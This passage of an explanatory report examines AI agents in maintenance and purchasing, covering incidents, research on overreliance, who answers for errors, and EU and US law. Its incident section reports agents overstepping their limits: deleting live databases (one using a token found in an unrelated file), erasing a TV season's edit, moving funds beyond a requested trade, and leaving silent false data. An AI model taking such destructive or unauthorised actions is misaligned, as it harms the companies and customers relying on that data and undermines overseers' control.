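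When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the facts.

Crane discovered the loss quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

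Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API as well, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The firms presumably still had to merge the recovered bookings with those they had taken or reconstructed over the weekend.

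### Other companies' incidents

Recovery does not always work. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition in October. The agent had access to the production server. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the deletion came weeks before release, erased months of work and left the show unable to air.

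In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The model reported the damage itself, and the headline of Antipov (2026) quotes it as saying, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame" (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames the developer's decision to give the agent unlimited permissions.

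Public evidence of agents placing wrong orders is scarcer. The closest case in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a financial transaction. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the user's report, the agent also moved about 1,446 units of a digital dollar currency, nearly the whole balance, into another trading account.

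Halamish and Tokarev also cite a press report of a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. An internal coding agent trying to fix a problem chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system, which took down tools that customers use to analyse their costs.

### How common is this?

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They counted 344 cases in which companies' AI systems caused damage, 188 of them without an attacker. These included 65 deletions and 23 "silent integrity failures", in which the agent left false or altered data behind.

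The count is weak evidence of how often agents cause damage. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, and a language model did the first round of sorting. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 344 or 188. The article also states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had recovered it a month before the article was published.

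The figures also don't show that deletions are more common than silent errors, because a company notices a missing database within minutes but may never discover a wrong value. If it does, it can often correct the record without telling anyone outside the company.

None of these incidents involved a maintenance or supply-chain system, and neither did the other examples that Halamish and Tokarev describe. The PocketOS incident comes closest, because the company's database recorded which vehicle each customer was due to collect. The lack of public cases is little reassurance, since a plant that finds 340 surplus seals has no reason to publicize them and may not know that an agent ordered them.

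## Why do users accept results they cannot check?

The planner who read "I have ordered the seals needed" could have opened the purchase order and seen that the quantity was 400. Accepting a system's incorrect output is called overreliance, which can have quite different causes.

A planner in the first week at the plant might open the order, read "400 seals" and not know enough to question it. An experienced planner would doubt the number immediately but may never see it, because the model's reply leaves it out. A busy planner knows enough to check the order and could open it with one click, but doesn't because thirty other jobs are waiting and the last hundred orders were fine.

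Putting the quantity in the reply would help the planner who never saw it. It would not help the newcomer, who needs training or a colleague to ask, and would help the busy planner only a little, since that planner needs a faster way to check or a better reason to check.

### Too little knowledge to judge

People who don't know a subject are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers had picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time.

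In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

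The researchers also had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure". When these phrases matched the models' internal probabilities, participants' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers didn't improve. Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they rejected a model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

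The models in this study, such as GPT-3.5, are long out of date. The difficulty probably remains with newer models, because a better explanation doesn't give readers the knowledge to test it. A warning can prompt a new planner to be careful, but it doesn't show how many seals to order, so it is most useful when the planner can ask somebody who knows. The model might not have given a warning about the 400 seals, because nothing in the data indicated a problem.

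In maintenance, the junior engineers who would gain most from an assistant are the least able to check it. *SuSi-RAG* (2026), which presents an assistant for equipment maintenance, reports that junior engineers, unlike experienced ones, struggle to find the cause of a fault and depend on procedures that senior engineers have added to. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) concludes that an assistant can usefully suggest repair procedures, but that experts must check and complete them.

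According to earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), novices tend to follow even bad advice, while experts tend to discount good advice, so giving the work to experts creates a different problem. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice from software, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

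### No access to the evidence

Some kinds of supporting information help users find errors, and others hide them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants reviewed details that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted detail, and a third read a model's explanation of why the detail was right.

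Participants worked faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article and judged the answers about as accurately. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complicated answers.

The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. But a product that displays the agent's reasons next to its recommendation does something similar. Those reasons are also model output, whereas the paragraphs came from the article itself.

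*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A planner can check in seconds whether a due date has passed, but checking whether 90 is the right number of seals to stock takes nearly as much work as calculating it. An explanation of the stock figure is therefore more likely to persuade the planner than to expose a mistake.

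In maintenance software, the equivalent of the paragraphs is the rows that came back. Suppose the reply about the seals had included three of the 400 work orders, chosen at random, with their due dates. Only 60 of the 400 were overdue, so the chance that all three were overdue is:

60/400 × 59/399 × 58/398 ≈ 0.3%

A planner who read the dates would almost certainly have seen a job that wasn't late. The check would fail if the planner read only the top three rows of a list sorted with the oldest jobs first, since those would all be overdue. A sample also can't reveal omissions. If the search had missed 20 overdue jobs instead of adding 340 others, every row the planner saw would be correct.

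### No time or no reason to look

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched for faults. She noted that companies automate a process because a computer does it better than a person, but then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly.

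Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators also stop watching closely when a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently.

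The half-hour limit may not apply to planners, since they don't watch one display all day. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a later review, is closer to office work. It found that complacency, or checking an automated system too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Most planners work under these conditions.

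Automation bias is a related tendency to favour a system's output over information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, such as approving the 400 seals, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system didn't flag, such as leaving a leaking pump out of a shutdown because an agent had closed its work order. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because no advice prompts a check. It is less clear who is most at risk. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence on both inexperience and time pressure as inconclusive.

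Some of this neglect is reasonable. Suppose that a check takes five minutes and always finds the error if there is one. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, a planner spends an average of 250 minutes checking for each error found. If a newer model is right 99.8% of the time, the figure rises to 2,500 minutes, about a working week. A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

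If the planner's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $5. Checking is worthwhile at 98% accuracy if a typical error would cost more than $250, and at 99.8% if it would cost more than $2,500. If the planner catches only half of the errors, both thresholds double. At $20 a seal, the 340 surplus seals cost $6,800, so an order with that much at stake would be worth checking in all of these cases.

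In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 German-speaking users described how they dealt with errors from language models. They often verified output that mattered to their work or private life but usually accepted answers to minor tasks unchecked. A maintenance planner may accept an order for pump seals for the same reason, because it looks minor and the planner has to guess the stakes before seeing any mistake.

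Effort also affects whether users accept wrong results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in AI said they did less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves said they did more. The survey relies on self-reports and shows only a correlation.

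### Can users learn how often a system is wrong?

The planner also has to guess the error rate, and experience may not help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. Some models argued for the right answer every time, some half of the time and some never.

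When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Participants relied heavily on the models from the start and became warier only after evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared models with human advisers, people trusted the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

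The researchers assigned the models answers to argue for, so the output was pushier than an agent's report of a count. The 123 participants in the first experiment, after exclusions, were psychology students, and the questions were deliberately hard. A planner knows more about pumps than most students know about physics puzzles, but gets worse feedback. The surplus seals may sit in a storeroom for a year before anyone asks about them, and a planner who never hears about the error will count the request as a success.

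A company could supply the missing feedback by having a knowledgeable person review a random sample of finished requests and tell users what went wrong. This would give users a measured error rate. Planting false results to keep users alert would be riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators who experience artificial failures stop trusting the system.

Users can also decide on their own answer before they see the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* and Riva and colleagues both cite evidence that measures such as requiring this reduce overreliance, although Riva and colleagues note that users like them less. A planner who has just typed "about 60" will probably question a recommendation of 400, as long as the reply includes the number.

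### An experiment with industrial managers

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, tested maintenance technicians or planners for overreliance on language models. In the closest study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Most were responsible for operations or production, and more than half for supply chains or logistics.

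The managers used a simulated factory's machine signals, alarms and maintenance records to answer questions about it. About half used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the others used a dashboard with charts and filters for the same data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the harder ones required combining more information.

| Task | Accuracy score, chatbot | Accuracy score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
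|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93 | 86 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87 | 83 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47 | 50 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the easy task. The other differences in time may be due to chance. The differences in accuracy may be too, although the paper's analyses give conflicting results for accuracy on the easy task.

Managers who used the chatbot rated the work as less demanding. In the study's estimates, this difference was smaller but still present on the hard task, where chatbot users were no more accurate and no faster than the other managers. An easy conversation may therefore give a manager the impression that a difficult question was simple.

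In an experiment by Figliè and colleagues, managers were no more willing to act on a chatbot's information alone than on a dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. However, the researchers asked managers what they would do but didn't observe their actual decisions. The researchers also planted no errors, so the experiment can't show how many false answers such managers would accept.

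### Did users ever understand planning software?

Planners relied on results they couldn't check long before language models arrived. An ERP system works out purchases from stock levels, delivery times and the list of parts in each product, and few of its users could repeat the calculation. One of Microsoft's planners told Simchi-Levi and colleagues that "understanding the output of the fulfillment plan is challenging". A conventional solver had produced the plan, and the planner was praising the language model that helped to explain it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person has no sound basis for accepting some of them and rejecting others.

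Users have two good reasons to trust a result from the older software without understanding it. The software returns the same output for the same input, and its makers tested it against a specification, a written statement of what it should do. If it calculated an order correctly in testing, it will do so again from the same figures. When one customer finds a fault, the maker can reproduce it and fix it for everyone.

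This reply is right about calculations but overstated for the software as a whole. A program can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct result. For example, the ordering formula in the experiments by Baek and colleagues would count lost deliveries as stock on the way every time. Specifications also have gaps. The maintenance system that ignored the "overdue" filter was conventional software, as were the APIs and wrappers behind most of the silent failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed.

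However, language models weaken both safeguards. When Long and colleagues repeated the beer game with identical customer demand, the same model incurred very different costs. Developers can reduce this variation by making a model always choose its most probable next word, but users seldom type exactly the same sentence twice. "Overdue pump jobs" and "pump work that's late" mean the same to a planner, but a model may not turn them into the same query.

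A language model that takes typed requests is harder to test against a specification than software with fixed inputs. A tester can try every permitted value of a status field but not every sentence a planner might type. For a request such as "get the panels sorted for next week", nobody has written down the correct result.

The older software also showed users more. A planner who set the "overdue" filter would normally see the list of work orders before ordering anything. If the list included 400 work orders that weren't due for months, the planner could see that something was wrong without understanding how the database ran the search.

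If an agent leaves calculations to tested software, the company can trust the arithmetic about as much as before, but it can't place the same trust in the agent's translation of the planner's request into a query. Unless the agent shows the query and the rows it returns, the planner is worse off at this step than with a filter on a screen.

### Do people stay able to judge?

Bainbridge expected automation to weaken the skills that supervision depends on. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who had once run a plant by hand could supervise its computers well for a time, but the next generation would lack that practice.

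System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) say they now spend less time devising solutions and more time evaluating and correcting what a model produces. Their expertise traditionally came from repetition, troubleshooting and their own mistakes. One participant who was "not a programmer" used a model to build bots in several unfamiliar programming languages, and presumably could not check them well.

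Several experiments have found that people learn less when a model does the work. In one by Shen and Tamkin, which Riva and colleagues describe, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant later scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites Barcaui's study of 120 people, in which those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot still scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

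These participants were learning a skill. The best-known evidence on people who already have one comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began routinely using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The AI was not a language model, and something else may have caused the drop, because the researchers only compared two periods.

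Other results are more reassuring. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then answered questions about it without one. Those who had used the assistant did not do detectably worse, and less educated participants did slightly better if they had used it. But the questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same problem. Riva and colleagues also report that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was down. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, senior lawyers kept an advantage on a later task without AI, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

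Users who delegate work to a model, as a planner does by typing "order the seals", probably learn less than those who ask it to explain. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who asked for explanations or posed conceptual questions learned more than those who delegated the work. However, the developers chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been keener to learn.

Most of this research measures whether people can still do a task, not whether they can spot a model's mistakes in it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study that comes closer, in which people verified claims. Participants judged claims better with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks.

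Planners could lose track of the backlog much sooner than they lose their skill. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a planner who goes through the overdue list every Monday knows that the backlog contains about 60 pump jobs and would recognize an order for 400 seals as absurd. If the planner stops reviewing the list, this knowledge goes out of date within weeks.

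Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Similarly, a planner could pull the overdue list without the agent every week or two. This would take a few minutes and also give the company an independent count to compare with the agent's.

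## Who answers for a wrong action?

The plant in the pump example receives an invoice for 400 seals, although it needed only 60. The supplier shipped what was on the purchase order. At least five other parties had some part in the mistake.

| Party | What it controlled | What it probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model turns sentences into tool calls | Anything about this plant or its software |
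| Software vendor | The API that ignored the "overdue" filter | How many pump jobs were overdue |
| Integrator, who connects the agent to the plant's systems | Which tools the agent could use, and any spending limit | Which filters the API ignores |
| Employer | Whether to use the agent, and with what checks | How often the agent is wrong |
| User | The wording of the request, and whether to open the order | What the search returned |

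One company can fill several of these roles. A plant with its own programmers, for example, may be its own integrator. But no party had all the information. The planner had a rough idea of the backlog, the agent received 400 rows, and nobody compared the two.

### Three reasons why nobody answers

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can show who was responsible, or nobody can fairly take the blame. It can arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

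Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened. If the plant kept only the agent's one-line reply, an investigator couldn't tell whether the planner forgot to type "overdue", the model left out the filter or the maintenance system ignored it. Better logs help investigators trace the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what went wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible.

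Even with a perfect log, the company may find that nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Perhaps the planner's request was clear, the model wrote a sensible query, and the integrator had tested fifty similar requests without finding a fault. Since more logging won't create that control, the company would have to give somebody the information and power to prevent the next error.

Even if everyone agrees on who made the mistake, the plant may still bear the loss because it has no legal claim or because its contract limits what it can recover. Only a different contract, insurance or a change in the law would shift the loss to someone else.

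### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly answer for what some machines do. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does, but Matthias held that this stops being fair when they can't predict its behaviour. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

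This argument only partly applies to language models. The model in a maintenance product normally doesn't change between requests or learn from the plant's orders. But nobody can predict what it will do with every sentence a planner might type. The beer game showed how much the same model's decisions can vary.

The usual reply is that organisations remain responsible for the tools they choose to deploy. An employer can't predict which purchase orders an agent will get wrong, but if the agent is right 98% of the time, the employer can expect about 20 wrong orders in every 1,000. Knowing this, it decides whether to let the agent place orders and up to what value. Employers already answer for many staff mistakes that they couldn't have foreseen individually. A company can also owe someone an explanation or compensation without deserving blame.

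This reply works well for familiar kinds of error, but Matthias's argument still partly holds when the kind of error is unexpected. PocketOS had little reason to expect that an agent working in a test copy would find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete the live database. The next company can't claim to be surprised in the same way, because the incident is now public.

The reply also leaves open who answers inside the company, and there the blame can easily land on the wrong person.

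### The nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the person closest to it takes the blame, even if that person controlled very little. Unlike the crumple zone of a car, the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as quoted in a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

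Pilots are a standard example. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software flies a modern aircraft for most of its time in the air, but US rules still make the pilots legally responsible for its operation. A newspaper column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the same idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

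The Uber case shows that a company and the person supervising its software can share the blame. In 2018, the company's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Police had found that the driver's phone was streaming a television show at the time, so the driver was partly at fault. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

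Elish analysed a handful of famous accidents, which can't show how often this happens. The concept is most useful for spotting badly designed jobs. Suppose the plant adds an approval step, and the planner clicks "Approve" on a screen that reads "Seals for overdue pump jobs". The planner's is now the only human name on the order. If the screen hid the quantity, the click gave the planner responsibility without control. If it showed "400 seals" in large type, the planner deserves a share of the blame.

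For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in law, healthcare, technology and other fields in 2024. They describe a broken chain of responsibility that runs from the developer to the user, who feels powerless. A company lawyer said their employer had no formal AI policy, which left staff in a "gray area". An analyst who checked everything said the tool only added to the "auditing" workload. The sample was small and included no maintenance planners, and company policies may well have improved since 2024.

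### Is the company bound by its agent's order?

In the United States, the plant would most likely have to pay for the seals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A federal law from 2000, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. The 1999 law's drafters mainly had simple programs in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated programs that act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the law accordingly.

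The 1999 law's rule for errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program. At the plant, the company's own program made the mistake, so the plant would have to rely on general contract law. Under that law, a court may release one side from its mistake if, for example, the other side had reason to know about it. A supplier might have reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 40,000 ordinary seals, but not in an order for 400.

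When a program trades by mistake, a court may have to decide whose knowledge of the mistake counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader, B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended. That approach is harder to use with a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule for which parts it orders or how many.

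*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision about a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

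The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. That reasoning helps outsiders such as customers, but it doesn't settle a dispute between a plant and its software vendor. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of hiring software, on the theory that the maker had acted as the employers' legal agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

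### When European law treats the software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that orders seals for an ordinary factory is almost certainly not in this class, but a maintenance agent at a waterworks or a power station might be.

One high-risk category is safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the operator must also be officially designated as a "critical entity".

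In the draft's examples, a tool that detects maintenance needs is high-risk if ignoring those needs could directly compromise the infrastructure. A predictive maintenance tool for a gas pipeline is not high-risk if separate safety systems would keep working independently. In a data centre, a fire alarm controller is high-risk, but software for managing trouble tickets is not. An agent that only recommends work orders seems closer to the trouble-ticket software.

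An agent that can close work orders is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor may sell an agent only to tidy the backlog, yet people could die if it closes the job for a leaking gas valve. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, two months before the amendment, so the final version may treat such cases differently.

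An agent that assigns jobs could be high-risk in any industry, because the Act's list includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor their performance. This may cover an agent that sends the technician with the fastest repair record to every urgent job, but probably not one that sends whoever is closest.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems, can themselves exempt some listed systems, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task. They cannot exempt systems that profile individuals, and the European Commission's draft also excludes systems that form part of an agentic AI system from this exemption.

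According to the German technology association VDE, the provider of a high-risk system must build in the technical means for human oversight, and the deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign people to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, who must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and tell workers about it before using it in the workplace. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and report the problem.

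The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This directly addresses the crumple-zone problem, at least in principle, because a company fails its duty if it assigns oversight to a planner who has no power to stop the agent.

None of these duties apply yet. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They moved the deadline for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

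A high-risk system in use before its deadline is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change. If it would, a product whose vendor changes models every few months would soon lose its exemption.

Companies that provide or use AI, including ordinary purchasing agents, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The July amendments softened this duty, so companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

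An integrator that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor must then hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the integrator to meet those duties without the vendor's help.

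### Injuries and business losses

Suppose an agent wrongly closes the work order for a leaking pump, nobody repairs it, and hot water burns a technician. The technician may have a claim against the software vendor under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

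The technician must prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the technician shows that the defect or the link is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

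The vendor can't avoid liability by pointing out that the employer also skipped an inspection, or by relying on a contract that excludes liability. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the technician was partly at fault. Courts will have to decide when a false entry in a work-order system makes the software unsafe enough to be defective.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, several companies may be liable together. The vendor is liable for the whole product, including components it chose to integrate. If IBM supplies a Maximo agent that contains OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120b, IBM can't refer a technician's claim to OpenAI. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, though the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could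 include a plant that builds its own agent.

The plant cannot claim under the directive for its 340 surplus seals, because only natural persons can claim, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. It does not cover a ruined production line, a corrupted stock database or a week of lost output, so for those the company has to rely on its contract and other national law.

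### What the vendor's contract leaves with the customer

Contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and many also exclude lost profits. If a plant pays $60,000 a year for its maintenance software and a wrongly closed work order causes a stoppage that costs $900,000, the plant bears at least $840,000 of the loss under such a cap. If the contract also excludes lost profits, and they make up most of the $900,000, the plant may recover almost nothing.

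Vendors capped their liability long before language models, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. A vendor that charges $60,000 can't insure every customer's factory, and the customer knows far better what a stoppage would cost. The argument is weaker for an agent that takes actions, because a vendor that decides how the agent searches and what its replies leave out controls much more of the risk than one that sells a screen for filtering records.

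Terms for language models commonly add that output may be wrong and that the customer must check it. Oracle similarly instructs supervisors, in a product guide, to review recommended actions for accuracy. After a loss, a vendor could cite such an instruction as evidence that the customer was careless. But a duty to review is reasonable only if the product shows the user what to review. The planner who read "I have ordered the seals needed" could check the order only by leaving the chat and opening it in the purchasing system.

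Some courts, such as Germany's, can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and large customers can often negotiate the terms. A plant could ask for a higher liability cap for losses from actions that no person approved, or for notice before the vendor changes the model. A hard spending limit on the agent may protect the plant better than either, because it doesn't depend on winning a dispute.

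### What a mechanic's signature means

Aviation has long made a named person answer for maintenance. In the United States, someone with the right certificate must approve an aircraft for return to service after maintenance. The record must describe the work and include that person's signature, certificate number and certificate type. A mechanic who deliberately makes a false entry can lose their certificate.

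A mechanic's signature covers more than a final look at the work. Under US rules, mechanics may use their licence for a job only if they understand the manufacturer's current instructions and the maintenance manuals for that specific operation. A mechanic may therefore use a language model to find the right page of the manual, but one who reads only the model's summary and tightens a bolt to the figure in it can't honestly claim to have met that requirement. If the figure is wrong, relying on the model would not excuse the mistake.

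This arrangement could easily create a moral crumple zone, but aviation law also places duties on the company. A US airline remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even when another firm does the maintenance. In the EU, authorised staff sign the release certificate on behalf of the maintenance organisation. Mechanics also have real power because they can refuse to sign. A planner who clicks "Approve" forty times a day may have no comparable power or protection.

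A signature is weaker protection against missing work. In the EU, the signer certifies that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered and that there is no known problem that endangers flight safety, whereas in the US the signature covers only the work performed. If an agent prepares the list of jobs and leaves out an inspection, the aircraft can fly without it even though every signature on the remaining jobs is accurate. Someone therefore has to answer for the list too. An airline that lets a model draft it would need a qualified person to compare it with the approved maintenance programme and sign separately for that comparison.

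Most factories have no equivalent of the aircraft mechanic's licence for routine repairs, and requiring one for seal orders would be excessive. They could apply the same principle to a few dangerous jobs, such as closing a work order on a pressure vessel. A named person would sign for something specific they had seen, such as the repaired valve, rather than for the agent's summary.

### What the log has to show

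A log that helps to assign responsibility has to distinguish between the parties' possible mistakes. For the seal order, it would need the following:

| What to record | In the pump example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and in what words | The planner's sentence, with the word "overdue" | Whether the request was clear |
| Whose permissions the agent used | The planner's right to buy parts | Who gave the agent the power to order |
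| Each query and the data it returned | An "overdue" filter, then 400 rows | Whether the model or the maintenance system lost the filter |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | The versions in use that day | Whether an update caused the error |
| What changed | A new purchase order for 400 seals | What someone has to undo |
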